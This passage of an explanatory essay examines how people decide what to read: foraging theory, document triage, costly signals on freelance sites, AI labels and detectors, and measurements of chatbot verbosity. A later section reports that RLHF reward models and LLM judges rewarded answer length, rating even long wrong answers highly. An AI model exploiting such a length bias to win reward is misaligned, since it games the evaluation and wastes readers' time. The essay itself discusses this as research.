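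People also tend to stay too long. *Patch leaving in humans* (Hutchinson, Wilke and Todd, 2008) describes a computer game in which 100 people caught fish for money and decided when to move to a fresh pond. Of the 100 players, 96 stayed longer on average than the best strategy required, and the groups caught fish at 72% to 86% of the rate that strategy would have produced. *Ageing is associated with exaggerated overstaying in foraging behaviour* reports the same tendency, stronger in older people.

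Readers who stay too long with each document may lose little by it. With the concise documents of the worked example, a reader who waits until their rate of learning falls to 1 unit a minute, less than half the ideal threshold, spends 3.2 minutes on each document and learns only 11% less per minute than the best reader. Leaving too early can reduce learning more. If every document becomes padded and the reader keeps the old threshold of 2.12 units a minute, they leave each one after 40 seconds and learn 31% less than they could with a lower threshold.

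Doctors looking up answers provide a test outside the laboratory. In *The application of foraging theory to the information searching behaviour*, Dwairy, Dowell and Stahl (2011) asked general practitioners in New Zealand to log a real search, and 71 did. Finding an answer took 17.8 minutes on average across all sources, counting unsuccessful searches. Dwairy and colleagues reason that a doctor who has found nothing in a source should leave it after about that long. The doctors actually left the first source after 8.8 minutes, the second after 17.8 and the third after 11.8.

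The match at the second source depends on a single hour-long search in a journal, without which the average there would be about 13.6 minutes. Leaving early can still be sensible, because a doctor may see within a few minutes that a book doesn't cover the question. The doctors also cared about more than speed, since a quarter of the times they found an answer, they went on to another source anyway, probably to check it.

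### When the important part comes late

News stories usually put the main facts first, so a reader's gain slows over time, as the theorem requires. But a mathematical proof may give the reader little until its last line, and a court judgment can run to many pages before the ruling. Calcagno and colleagues note that the gain curve only has to flatten at some stage, so the theorem still applies when the start is slow, but a reader who goes only by the current rate of gain would give up during that slow start.

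Suppose a concise document from the worked example begins with half a minute of empty introduction. A reader who knows what follows should stay, because the introduction and the next 1.7 minutes together yield 2.6 units a minute, well above the average of 2.12. Readers who go by the current rate would leave at once, since it is zero during the introduction. If the introduction lasts a full minute, staying is no better than switching to another document, because waiting through the introduction takes as long as switching.

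The theorem also assumes that the reader is free to leave. A solicitor checking a contract or a nurse reading a patient's allergies can't move on when the text gets dull. They lose time to padding rather than missing content. They need 4.6 minutes to get 90% of the information from the concise document and 9.2 minutes from the padded one, and they can't switch to a better document elsewhere. The same worker may have to read a safety notice to the end but be free to drop a newsletter after two sentences.

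### When a good opening is a reason to leave

Satisficing also assumes that if the opening is good, the rest will be too. As Duggan and Payne warned, this assumption fails when the important facts are spread evenly or at random, and the fishing game helps to explain why.

Hutchinson and colleagues varied how the fish were distributed among the ponds. In some versions a few ponds were very rich and others nearly empty, so an early catch suggested a rich pond and was a reason to stay. In another version every pond held nine or ten fish. Each catch there was a reason to leave sooner, since it left one fewer fish to find and revealed nothing about the pond's quality. When fish are scattered randomly and independently, the two effects cancel out, and the best strategy is to leave after a fixed time regardless of the catch.

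Players didn't make these distinctions. In every version, they stayed at a pond about 19 seconds longer for each catch, which suited only the uneven ponds. Simonelli, Nuzzi and colleagues (2025), in *Human foraging strategies flexibly adapt to resource distribution and time constraints*, report more flexibility, so the particular game may partly explain the failure. Still, a reader who takes every good opening as a sign of more to come would be making the same mistake.

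A repetitive document resembles the evenly stocked ponds because the more a reader has already gained from it, the less is left. If a report makes its main point in the first section and restates it in each of the next nine, those nine sections add almost nothing for anyone who has read the first. Duggan and Payne give such redundancy as one reason that gain slows down, since a reader who can get the gist from any paragraph will get it from the first.

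When repetition is spread evenly through a document, leaving early is a good policy on average, but readers lose the signs they would use to spot exceptions. Suppose the seventh section of such a report adds that the results apply only to adults. If that section opens with the same restatement as the others, a satisficing reader will leave it at the first sentence and miss the restriction.

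## How do people choose what to read, and do the usual signs of quality still work?

Someone with 20 unread documents and an hour to read has to guess which ones are worth opening. They go by what they can take in quickly, such as the title, the first page, the layout, the length and the sender's name. When people wrote everything themselves, most of these took some effort to get right. An AI system can now produce all of them in seconds, except for a name the reader already trusts.

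### What readers look at first

Buchanan and Loizides compared triage on paper and on screen in 2007. Loizides recorded it in more detail in *Understanding and Conceptualising the Document Triage Process* (2012). He asked 20 experienced readers of academic papers to rate 16 papers from 1 to 10 for relevance to one of two topics, with no time limit. The papers ran from two to 29 pages. Software logged which part of each paper was on screen and for how long, which gave 320 records.

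The first page took up 48% of the viewing time. It stayed on screen for about 23 seconds on average, compared with about five seconds across all pages. In 43 of the 320 cases people never looked past the first page, and in another 30 they spent less than 10% of their time beyond it. Two people accounted for 22 of those 43 cases, so readers seem to differ a lot in how much they rely on the opening.

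Loizides named four common paths through a document:

| Path | What the reader did | Cases | People who did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-up | Studied the first page, then scrolled through the rest with a few stops | 229 | 20 |
| Flatline | Looked at the first page and little or nothing else | 73 | 18 |
| Begin and end | Studied the opening, then jumped to the conclusion | 33 | 20 |
| Mountain | Went through to the end, then back towards the beginning | 23 | 12 |

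(Some cases mixed two paths, so the counts add up to more than 320.)

The later a page came, the fewer people looked at it (a correlation of −0.79) and the less time they spent on it (−0.41). Views of plain text, with no heading, picture or bold type, were the shortest. They lasted 1.4 seconds on average, and many lasted less than 0.3. One participant said of such pages, "I just scroll without reading". People slowed down at headings and conclusions, but they reached only about 60% of the conclusions.

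This software couldn't record where on the screen people were looking, so Loizides used an eye tracker in later experiments. More than 75% of participants looked closely at the first five or so lines under a heading, and then attention dropped sharply. People also told him they usually went beyond the first page to confirm a decision they had already made.

Experience changes some of these habits. *Investigating and Assisting Interactive Document Triage in Electronic Environments* (Loizides, 2010) describes 20 people with a computer science background who were new to academic research and had five days to write a proposal. They relied on titles even more than on abstracts. At first they looked at only one page of search results before trying a new search, but as they got to know the subject, they looked through three to five pages.

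It's harder to say how good these quick decisions are. Experts had judged all the papers in the 20-person study relevant, so the ratings should have been high throughout. But papers with a lot of emphasised text were rated highly, pictures helped a little, and participants complained about a paper with no headings. Readers apparently treated layout as a sign of relevance. With no irrelevant papers in the set, the study couldn't measure how often a good first page persuades people to accept a bad document.

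### Search pages with an AI answer at the top

Readers also sort through a lot of material in search results before they open anything. Search engines now often put an AI-written answer above the usual links. Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026), in *An Eye Tracking Study*, tracked the eyes of 36 people on copies of ten Google pages laid out this way. On average, people looked at the AI answer for about 27 seconds and at the ten ordinary results for about 15 seconds in total, even though the results contained 2.8 times as many words. That is 170 milliseconds per word for the AI answer and 34 for the results.

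People still looked mostly at the top left of the page, as in older studies, but the AI answer is now there. It received 59% of the looking time, and the first ordinary result received 9%. In an earlier study of pages with only ordinary results, the first one received 31%, though the participants and page designs were different. Position probably isn't the whole explanation, because older research found that people looked most at the first ordinary result even when adverts came before it.

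The extra attention didn't reflect greater trust. Of the 33 people who answered a written question about this, 15 trusted the ordinary results more, 12 trusted the AI answer more, and six gave mixed answers or saw no difference. Nearly everyone who trusted the AI answer mentioned its convenience, which is a poor reason to believe it. Allawati and colleagues had removed the source links from the AI answers, which may explain some of the distrust, since four people complained about missing sources. Participants also couldn't change the search terms, which they could have done at home.

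### Why effort can be a sign of quality

Martsinovich's "proof-of-thought" is an informal version of the costly signal, an idea the economist Michael Spence set out in 1973. A costly signal is a sign of quality that people can trust because it is harder for low-quality senders to produce. Spence's example was education, but the reasoning also applies to job applications.

Suppose a client will pay $25 more to a programmer who seems capable, and treats a proposal tailored to the job as a sign of capability. A capable programmer understands the job quickly and can write the proposal with $10 worth of effort. A weak programmer has to puzzle over the job description, so the same proposal takes $40 worth. The capable programmer gains $15 by writing it and the weak one would lose $15, so only the capable one writes one. The client can then tell them apart, even if nothing in the proposal is informative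 in itself.

A signal of this kind works when

cost to a good sender < benefit of sending it < cost to a poor sender

High effort alone doesn't make a proposal informative. If writing a tailored proposal took $20 of effort for both programmers, both would write one and the client would learn nothing. The same happens when an AI tool cuts the effort to $1 for both. Neither can safely stop tailoring proposals, since a programmer who sends a generic one when everyone else sends a tailored one may look worse than average.

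The argument also applies to reports and memos. People who understood a subject used to find it easier to write a clear first page with accurate headings, so readers could treat such a page as some evidence of the quality of the rest.

### Job applications before and after ChatGPT

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) tests this reasoning with data from Freelancer.com, a website where clients hire people for short jobs. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024. Applicants name a price and write a short proposal, like a cover letter. An AI model scored each proposal from 0 to 18, mainly on how well it fitted the job. Near-copies of a worker's other proposals got no credit for fit.

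Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a proposal that scored about three points higher (one standard deviation) improved a worker's chances as much as asking for $26 less. Clients had good reason to prefer such proposals, because workers who spent longer on an application generally wrote a better-fitting one and were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. The average application took only about a minute and a half, so a signal can be useful even when it takes little time to produce.

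| | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Applications the client probably considered | 12 | 17 |
| Average length of a proposal | 89 words | 111 words |
| Average score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut worth as much as one standard deviation in score | $26 | $15 |
| Did the score predict a five-star job? | Yes | No |

(The later scores, and the last two rows, cover jobs posted after 26 March 2024.)

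Clients received twice as many applications, which were also longer, and considered a smaller share of them. Proposals from the website's own AI writing tool averaged 155 words and scored 11.9, which few people had reached by hand. Among workers who used the tool, those who spent more time on an application got lower scores. Time spent still predicted good work, but clients can't see how long a worker spent, and they could no longer infer it from the proposal.

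The proposals' scores varied more than before. Clients could still see that one proposal fitted the job better than another, but they could no longer use this to predict who would do the job well.

To estimate the effect on hiring, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market before ChatGPT and removed written proposals as a signal. In the simulation, clients hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Nobody observed these changes in real hiring, and the simulation probably overstates them, because real clients still gave proposals some weight. Clients were about as well off in the model, since wages fell by 5%. The capable workers lost most, because they tended to have higher costs and couldn't easily compete on price.

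Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same website in 2023, around the launch of its AI writing tool. They measured how well a letter fit the job by the words it shared with the job description. After the launch, the link between fit and hearing back from the client weakened by 52%. It weakened even for letters written without the tool, which makes sense because clients couldn't tell which letters those were.

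Experienced clients reacted more strongly than inexperienced ones. But Cui and colleagues found no evidence that overall hiring, job completion or wages changed. Their data end five months after the launch, and they treat this finding as preliminary. The finding also doesn't rule out the shift in the simulation, because clients could hire as many people as before but choose worse ones.

### Length and ease of reading

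Readers sometimes take length as a sign that somebody has worked something out. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people a language model's answers to test questions and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. Adding another paragraph with a language model takes almost no effort, so length can easily mislead readers, even when nobody intends it to.

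Length doesn't always impress readers. In Loizides's triage study, a paper's length had little effect on how relevant people thought it was. But judging relevance is quite different from judging an answer. People can usually tell from the title whether a paper is about tablet computers, while those who can't check an answer may rely on how thorough the explanation looks.

People also tend to mistake easy reading for a sign that a person wrote the text. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025), 254 Czech speakers read pairs of extracts of about 100 words, one written by a person and the other by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Both extracts continued the same original text. Participants said which was easier to read and which was human. They tended to assume that the more readable extract was the human one, but they found the human extract more readable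 in only about 30% of pairs.

Participants who got no feedback identified the human text in 55% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%. They were least accurate when they felt most certain. With feedback after every pair, accuracy rose to 65%, partly because people learned not to rely on readability.

The instructions to GPT-4o allowed factual errors, yet people found its extracts easier to read, so they couldn't use readability to judge whether the content was true. GPT-4o is now an old model, and the extracts were too short to reveal some problems, such as repetition, that would show up in a long report.

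### When good documents are rare

A sign of quality can also become less useful without getting easier to fake. Suppose 80% of good documents and 20% of poor ones have a neat first page, and a reader opens only documents with a neat first page. If half of 100 documents are good, the reader opens 40 good ones and 10 poor ones, so 80% of what they read is good.

Now suppose the same 50 good documents arrive with 950 poor ones, so that one in 20 is good. The reader opens the same 40 good documents but also 190 poor ones, so only 17% of what they read is good. To find those 40, they now have to open 230 documents instead of 50.

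In general,

share of reading that is good = *sg* ÷ [*sg* + *f*(1 − *g*)]

where *g* is the share of arriving documents that are good, *s* is the share of good documents with the sign, and *f* is the share of poor documents with it. More poor documents reduce *g*, and cheap polish raises *f*. The table keeps *s* at 80%.

| Share of poor documents with the sign | Half of the documents are good | One in 20 is good |
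|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 17% |
| 50% | 62% | 8% |
| 80% | 50% | 5% |

In the bottom row, choosing by the sign is no better than choosing at random. For 80% of the chosen documents to be good again when one document in 20 is good, the reader would need a sign that only about 1% of poor documents have.

Checking for two signs of quality, such as a neat first page and good headings, helps if poor documents with one are no more likely to have the other. If the two signs are also equally informative, reading only documents that have both raises the share of good documents among those read from 17% to 46%. The reader then misses 36% of the good documents instead of 20%. But an AI system that writes a neat first page will usually write good headings too, so checking both adds little.

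The percentages are invented, and a real reader would adjust, perhaps by raising their standards or by closing a poor document after a few seconds, as information-foraging models would predict. Those seconds still add up over 190 poor documents.

### Judging by the sender

If the text reveals less about quality, readers can look at who sent it. Cui and colleagues found that clients on Freelancer.com did this. As cover letters became less useful for judging workers, the link between a worker's reputation score, which reflects past jobs and reviews, and hearing back from a client grew 22% stronger. The researchers point out that this may favour established workers over newcomers.

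Reputation is harder to fake than polish because it takes years to build and a few bad documents can damage it. If a colleague sends three padded reports in a row, readers are likely to skip the fourth. AI makes padded reports easier to write, but the sender still loses as much trust by sending them.

Reputation is a limited replacement for the old signs. Galdin and Silbert estimate that, apart from the proposal, everything clients could see about a worker, including reputation, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability, while the proposal's score had a correlation of 0.55 with ability. Reputation may work better in offices, because most people at work know which of their colleagues are careful, whereas more than 99.9% of the applications in the study came from people who had never worked for that client.

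### Refusing to read AI text

Some readers now reject text because of how it was produced. On 15 August 2026, a user of the social network X posted "AI;DR (AI; didn't read)", a play on TL;DR, "too long; didn't read". The post had more than 16,000 likes two days later, when the start-up executive Manelius (2026) adopted the phrase as a personal policy in *AI;DR (AI; Didn’t Read)*. He won't read AI output that the sender hasn't reviewed and edited, and says he could ask Claude himself if he wanted its answer. He makes an exception for cases such as customer support, where nobody expects a personal touch.

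This is an attempt to bring back a signal that takes effort to send, since the sender has to do some work before Manelius does. But he can't see how much work the sender did. He can recognise a long block of pasted text, but he can't tell when a sender has changed the opening of a draft and never read the rest.

Evidence from job applications gives his policy some support. Cui and colleagues found that workers sent most of the AI tool's letters with little or no editing. When the same worker spent one standard deviation more time editing, the chance of a job offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, a difference of about two-thirds of the average offer rate for AI-assisted applications. Editing may have improved the letters, or workers may have edited more carefully when applying for jobs that suited them. Either way, a reader who refused every AI-assisted letter would also have refused the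 carefully edited ones.

Labels would at least tell readers when a text involved AI. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) tested labels on news articles of about 250 to 300 words. All participants first read four articles without labels. Half then read articles with a one-line label, such as a statement that an AI tool had largely generated the text. The other half saw a short paragraph saying what the AI had done and that a journalist had checked the result.

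The 30 readers in the eye-tracking data spent about 59 seconds looking at an article with a one-line label, 49 seconds at one with a detailed label, and 53 seconds at one without a label. The difference between a one-line label and no label was reliable only for lifestyle articles (58 seconds versus 47), and readers didn't report that any of the labels made reading harder. Prajod and colleagues suggest that a short label makes people wonder what the AI did, so they examine the article more closely. That fits the interviews, in which several people called the one-line labels vague. The comparison with unlabelled articles is weaker than the comparison between labels because readers always saw the unlabelled ones first.

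In everyday reading, many people might not notice a label. The researchers told participants to read the labels, but six of the 40 people they recruited said they had missed or ignored them in at least one session. The analysis excludes those six. Six people also said that detailed labels were too long and that readers would probably skip them, like cookie notices.

A label also shows where a text came from, but not whether it is any good. Prajod and colleagues cite earlier research in which people thought headlines labelled as AI-generated were less accurate, whether they were true or false. A reader who reacts this way becomes more suspicious without getting better at telling good text from bad.

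### What refusal by origin throws away

Suppose AI wrote 90% of the poor documents in the earlier example and half of the good ones. If one document in 20 is good, refusing all AI text raises the share of good reading from 5% to 21%, slightly higher than selecting by a neat first page did, but it also discards half of the good documents. That may be acceptable for someone sorting unsolicited sales emails, but it would be a bad policy for a doctor reading referral letters.

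The calculation also assumes that the reader can tell which documents AI wrote. The Czech participants who got no feedback mistook the AI text for the human one in 45% of pairs. A colleague who knows how the sender normally writes can probably do better.

*The fight against AI workslop* (Boran, 2026) reports a 2023 Stanford study in which seven popular AI detectors flagged 61% of essays by non-native English speakers as machine-written, but were nearly perfect on essays by students born in the United States. Detectors tend to flag simple, predictable wording, which people often use in a language they are still learning. Detectors may have improved since then, but a reader who suspects that plain or slightly stiff English is machine-written could make the same mistake.

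Some people have good reason to use AI. Boran's examples are someone writing in a second or third language and someone with dyslexia, either of whom may use it to write down what they already know. A strict AI;DR rule treats them the same as a colleague who pastes in an answer without reading it. Asking the sender about the document in person would distinguish them better, because someone who understands what they sent can answer more easily than someone who never read it. This also takes some of the reader's time, so it only makes sense for documents that matter.

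## Is AI-written text really longer, emptier or harder to read?

People who refuse to read AI text usually complain that it is too long, contains very little information, or is tiring to read. A text can have one of these faults without the others. A horoscope, for example, is short and easy to read but contains almost no information.

Each complaint also needs its own measure. Length is a count of words, which means little until someone compares it with the number the reader needed. Emptiness is a lack of useful content per word, and it depends on what the reader wants to know. Difficulty is effort per word, which researchers usually estimate from how long people's eyes rest on each word. Two simple formulas connect them:

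reading time = number of words × time per word

useful information per minute = useful information per word ÷ minutes per word

Padding reduces the useful information per word. Putting the same content in fewer words increases it, but each word then takes longer to read, so the reader may not save any time.

### Why surprisal doesn't measure usefulness

Surprisal looks like a good candidate for measuring how much a text tells its reader. It is a number for how unexpected a word is, given the words before it:

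*S*(*w*<sub>*t*</sub>) = −log<sub>2</sub> *P*(*w*<sub>*t*</sub> | *w*<sub>1</sub>, …, *w*<sub>*t*−1</sub>)

Here *P* is the probability that a language model assigns to the word *w*<sub>*t*</sub> given the text before it. A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of one in a thousand has a surprisal of about 10 bits. After "she sealed the letter in an", the surprisal of "envelope" is close to zero and that of "aquarium" is very high.

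People generally take longer to read words with high surprisal, so surprisal helps predict reading effort, but it doesn't measure usefulness. Words drawn at random from a list of 50,000 have an average surprisal of at least log<sub>2</sub>(50,000), or about 15.6 bits, because no model can predict them. That is well above the figure for ordinary prose, so by this measure a page of random words would be more informative than any report. Similarly, a ten-digit phone number carries about 33 bits whether or not the reader has any use for it.

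Very useful words can also score low. If a board thinks an audit is equally likely to have found fraud or not, a "yes" or "no" carries one bit, though it may be the only word in the report that matters to them.

The score also depends on which language model calculates it. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, note that larger models often predict human reading times less well than smaller ones. Large models are trained on far more text than any person reads and can use the whole of a long document at once, while people forget. A term defined on page two of a report may be easy for a model to predict on page 30 but still puzzle a reader.

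### Measuring how far a document shrinks

The accounting researchers Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2023) came closer to measuring emptiness in *Bloated Disclosures*. They had ChatGPT summarise company reports and defined "bloat" as the share of the length that disappeared:

bloat = 1 − (length of summary ÷ length of original)

A 10,000-word report that shrinks to 2,500 words when summarized has a bloat of 0.75. The summaries were much shorter than the original reports, and their tone explained the stock market's reaction better than the tone of the originals did. At companies with more bloated reports, share prices reflected information less efficiently and some investors appeared to know more than others.

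That is reasonable evidence that investors didn't need much of the text. It doesn't prove that bloat caused the problems in the market, because a company with complicated finances may have both a long report and a share price that is hard to judge. The measure also counts everything the summary leaves out as bloat, so a report scores as more bloated if ChatGPT drops a warning about a lawsuit. People wrote these reports before ChatGPT existed, so the study shows that humans produce bloat but not whether AI systems produce more.

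### How much chatbots add to a short answer

Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, avoided the need for a summary by choosing questions with an obvious shortest answer. Their test, YapBench, has 304 English prompts of three kinds:

- 60 are empty or unclear, such as "42", "help" or a row of smiley faces, and call for a brief request to clarify or an acknowledgement.
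- 126 ask for one fact, such as who wrote *1984*.
- 118 ask for a single line of computer code.

For each prompt, the researchers wrote a "minimal sufficient" answer, the shortest one that is still correct and clear to a typical user. A model's score on a prompt is

excess = max(0, *L* − *B*)

where *L* is the length of its answer in characters and *B* is the length of the minimal one. In one of their examples, the question is the freezing point of water in Celsius and the minimal answer is "0". An answer that adds the Fahrenheit figure and a note on impurities has 147 characters, so its excess is 146.

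They took the median excess for each kind of prompt and averaged the three medians. The table shows ten of the 76 entries.

| Model | Unclear prompts | Facts | One line of code | Overall excess (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 23 |
| GLM-4.7 | 138.5 | 58.5 | 2 | 66 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 | 87 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 | 101 |
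| Gemini 3 Pro | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 | 226 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 283.5 | 130 | 441.5 | 285 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 234.5 | 303 | 741 | 426 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 391 | 195.5 | 1,033 | 540 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

English words average about six characters, counting the space. At 250 words a minute, a reader spends about four seconds on Claude Opus 4.5's typical excess text and almost a minute on GLM-4.5's.

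The least wordy model was also one of the oldest, so neither capable nor weaker models have to give long answers. Models also differ in when they go on too long. GPT-5 added almost nothing when asked for a plain fact but wrote about 270 unnecessary characters when the prompt was unclear. Many models responded to a vague message by guessing what the user wanted instead of asking. One Gemini model responded to the prompt "42" with a list of facts that included the atomic number of molybdenum and the angle at which rainbows appear.

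Whether extra text is wasted depends on the reader. When asked for the largest desert in the world, Gemini 3 Pro answered Antarctica and explained that low rainfall, not heat, defines a desert. Someone who expected the Sahara may think the answer is a mistake without that explanation. But the model then listed the three largest deserts, which nobody had asked for.

Extra text can also introduce errors. An answer from Grok 4.1 Fast correctly gave Mercury as the smallest planet, but added that Pluto has a larger diameter, which contradicted the answer's own figures (4,879 kilometres for Mercury and 2,377 for Pluto). YapBench doesn't check answers for correctness, so it counts a false addition the same as a true one.

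The published results include no model released after 2025. Borisov and colleagues also sent the prompts without the background instructions that consumer chatbots usually receive, which may ask for shorter answers. More importantly, a four-second excess on a trivia question doesn't show how much a model would pad a 3,000-word report. The researchers avoided such tasks because a report has no one-line answer.

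### Are answers getting longer?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reported in 2025 that language models' responses to benchmark questions were getting longer. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), a paper from the data company DatologyAI, cites Epoch's finding that average output grew by a factor of about 2.2 a year for ordinary models and about five a year for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Reasoning models produced about eight times as much text as ordinary ones.

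Readers never see much of the text that AI models generate. Most recent commercial models hide their raw reasoning, but developers charge for the reasoning and the answer together, according to Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*. Billed output can therefore grow fivefold while the visible answer stays the same length.

The figure for ordinary models is better evidence about what people read, since those models have no separate reasoning stage. But benchmark questions are mostly exam problems, where writing out the steps helps a model get the right answer, so longer answers to them don't imply longer emails.

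YapBench counted only visible answers and found a much weaker trend. Among the 57 models with known release dates, newer ones were slightly wordier, with a correlation of 0.21, so release date accounted for only about 4% of the variation between models (0.21 squared).

### How training rewarded length

Chatbots became wordy partly because of how companies trained them. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, and then adjust the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. If people choose the longer answer even slightly more often, the reward model can end up giving answers higher scores for their length alone, and the chatbot will then write more even when the extra text adds no information.

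This effect can be large. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* describes a 2024 study in which Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone and still got most of the improvement that human feedback appeared to bring.

Automated judging added to the problem. Researchers often have one language model grade another because human graders are slow and expensive. In work that Borisov and colleagues review, GPT-4 tended to rate longer answers above shorter ones of similar quality. On some very easy problems, it even rated a long wrong answer above a short correct one. A developer who used such a judge to choose between two versions of a chatbot would tend to release the wordier one.

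This preference is partly justified. Another study in the same review found that longer answers win largely because they contain more information, and a person comparing two answers may reasonably choose the one that covers more. But people paid to judge answers have no deadline, so unlike a busy employee, they lose nothing by reading another paragraph.

Models may also write more when they are unsure. Borisov and colleagues cite research in which models gave wordy answers even when told to be concise. The wordy answers were often less accurate than concise ones and were more common when the models' own probabilities showed uncertainty. A long answer to a simple question may therefore be a slight reason for doubt, although readers tend to find long explanations convincing.

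Since then, evaluators have started to correct for length. A 2024 version of AlpacaEval, a widely used automated comparison of models, estimates which answer would win if both were equally long. This correction raised its correlation with rankings based on human votes from 0.94 to 0.98, and lowered the scores of some models that had done well by writing a lot.

Some newer models are also less wordy than their predecessors. GLM-4.5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had the worst score on YapBench, but GLM-4.7 came fourth. OpenAI's main models went from an excess of 253 characters for GPT-4 Turbo to 87 for GPT-5.2, and Google's Gemini Pro went from 540 to 226 in one generation. The scores don't show what the companies did, but drops this large show that wordiness isn't a fixed feature of language models.

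Training data can change how long a model's answers are. DatologyAI trained small models to answer questions about images using concise, carefully selected examples. Its largest model averaged about 30 tokens (pieces of words) per answer, while a Qwen model of similar size averaged 1,284. Their accuracy was similar, at 69.1% for DatologyAI's model and 70.4% for Qwen's. The comparison favors DatologyAI's model, since the company sells data selection and the Qwen count includes the model's reasoning, but it still shows that some tasks need very little text.

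### The same facts in different words

Comparing reading effort per word requires two texts with the same content. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, from October 2026, used 500 news articles by 50 authors. The researchers asked GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, to rewrite each article in its own words without adding or omitting facts. The model refused four because of sensitive content, which left 496 pairs.

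The researchers trained a program to predict how long people look at each word, using eye-tracking data from readers of *Guardian* articles, an Agatha Christie novel and encyclopedia entries. They then applied it to both versions of every article instead of having people read the pairs in an experiment.

| Average per article | Human original | AI rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 511 | 496 |
| Predicted total reading time | 117.1 seconds | 115.6 seconds |
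| Predicted time per word | 229.9 milliseconds | 233.4 milliseconds |
| Letters per word | 4.95 | 5.25 |
| Vocabulary diversity score | 103 | 135 |
| Average surprisal | 2.95 | 2.76 |

The AI versions were about 3% shorter but took slightly longer to read per word, so a reader would save only a second and a half on a two-minute article.

The program's typical error was 15 to 16 milliseconds a word for a single text, more than four times the difference between the two versions. Averaging over 496 pairs would remove most of the random error but not a consistent error. The program learned only from human writing, so if it overestimates how much AI-style wording slows people down, it would do so in every pair.

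Part of the difference in time per word may also come from removing short words. Shortening "the roof of the old house" to "the old house's roof" cuts "of" and one "the". People read those words very quickly, so removing them raises the average time per word even if the text is no harder to understand. The results fit this explanation, since predicted time per word tended to rise more in articles that the AI shortened more (the correlation between change in word count and change in time per word was −0.46).

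The AI's words were longer and rarer but easier to predict from context. An uncommon word can still be predictable, as "precipitation" is in a weather report. The rewrites reported the same facts with a much more varied vocabulary, so the word variety that Pilgrim and colleagues measured can increase even when the amount of information doesn't.

The experiment can't show whether AI text is padded, because the instructions fixed the content and ruled out additions, and the original article gave the model a length to follow. An employee who types a one-line request for a strategy document gives the model neither set content nor a target length. To test for padding, researchers would have to give people and AI systems the same brief request, then measure how many of a reader's questions each document answers per minute of reading.

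### Why some AI sentences are hard to follow

The rewrites were ordinary news stories. Clark and colleagues studied what AI systems write in conversation, in programming work and in essays. They tested nine recent models, including four Claude models and three versions of GPT-5.6, along with five smaller ones. They counted constructions that earlier experiments had linked to slow reading, such as these:

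| Construction | Example from a model | Why it can slow readers down |
|---|---|---|
| Clause without "that" | "the job you hate" | The reader must work out where the clause begins |
| Noun used as a verb | "calendar it" | The reader expects a noun |
| Thing doing what people or animals do | "The whole conversation is eating its own tail" | The subject doesn't fit the verb literally |
| Three or more nouns in a row | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | The reader must work out which nouns belong together |

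A row of nouns can be misread, as in the headline "Squad Helps Dog Bite Victim", which could mean that the squad helped a dog bite someone. Clark and colleagues also measured the distance between grammatically linked words, such as a subject and its verb, and counted word pairs that never occurred in a large sample of other text.

All nine recent models used unusual word pairs more often than human writers did, and more often gave inanimate subjects to verbs that normally take a person or animal. Most also placed related words farther apart. In conversation, most used more strings of nouns and left out "that" more often.

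Some of the human comparisons are imperfect. The comparisons for unusual word pairs and misplaced subjects used highly graded essays by American pupils aged roughly 11 to 18. The models weren't told to write like pupils, and a professional journalist might also use stranger phrases than a 14-year-old. The comparison for conversation used film subtitles.

A second comparison avoids this problem. Clark and colleagues used software to translate every sentence into Japanese and back, which kept most of the meaning but replaced the wording. If a construction became rarer after the round trip, the model could have used a plainer one. Most of the hard constructions became rarer in the recent models' text, especially in conversation and programming.

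Translation software tends to replace unusual wording with common phrases, so some of this drop would happen with any lively writing. But text from the small Llama models changed little, which suggests that translation alone doesn't explain it. In Olmo, another family of small models, the effect grew from the basic version to the one trained to follow instructions, and again to the one trained to reason. This suggests that the later stages of training are a cause.

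### What happens when every word has a price

Clark and colleagues suspect that newer training methods encourage compressed language. Developers now train models heavily on mathematics and programming, where software can check the answer and no person has to understand the explanation. If a model also has limited room for text, it benefits from using fewer words.

They tested this idea on a small Qwen model that turned lists of facts into sentences. The reward was

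reward = *c* − *λ* × (number of tokens)

where *c* is 1 if the sentence is correct and in the right format, and 0 if it isn't. The penalty *λ* ranged from 0 to 0.1 per token. Every list allowed at least two correct sentences, which usually differed by a single token, such as "the book the professor wrote" and "the book that the professor wrote".

With no penalty, the model mostly used the version with "that" in some training runs and the version without it in others. With even the smallest penalty, it used the version without "that" more than 98% of the time. People use both versions and tend to include "that" when the words after it are hard to predict. The penalized model lost this pattern, which helps readers.

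Developers can limit such changes by penalising a model for drifting from its original behaviour. If *β* is the strength of this second penalty and the short version saves Δ tokens, then in theory training should multiply the odds of choosing the short version by

*e*<sup>*λ*Δ/*β*</sup>

With the researchers' values of *λ* = 0.1 and *β* = 0.04, saving one token multiplies the odds of choosing the shorter version by about 12. A model that at first chose each version equally often would end up choosing the shorter one about 92% of the time. In the experiment, this restraint made the shift more gradual.

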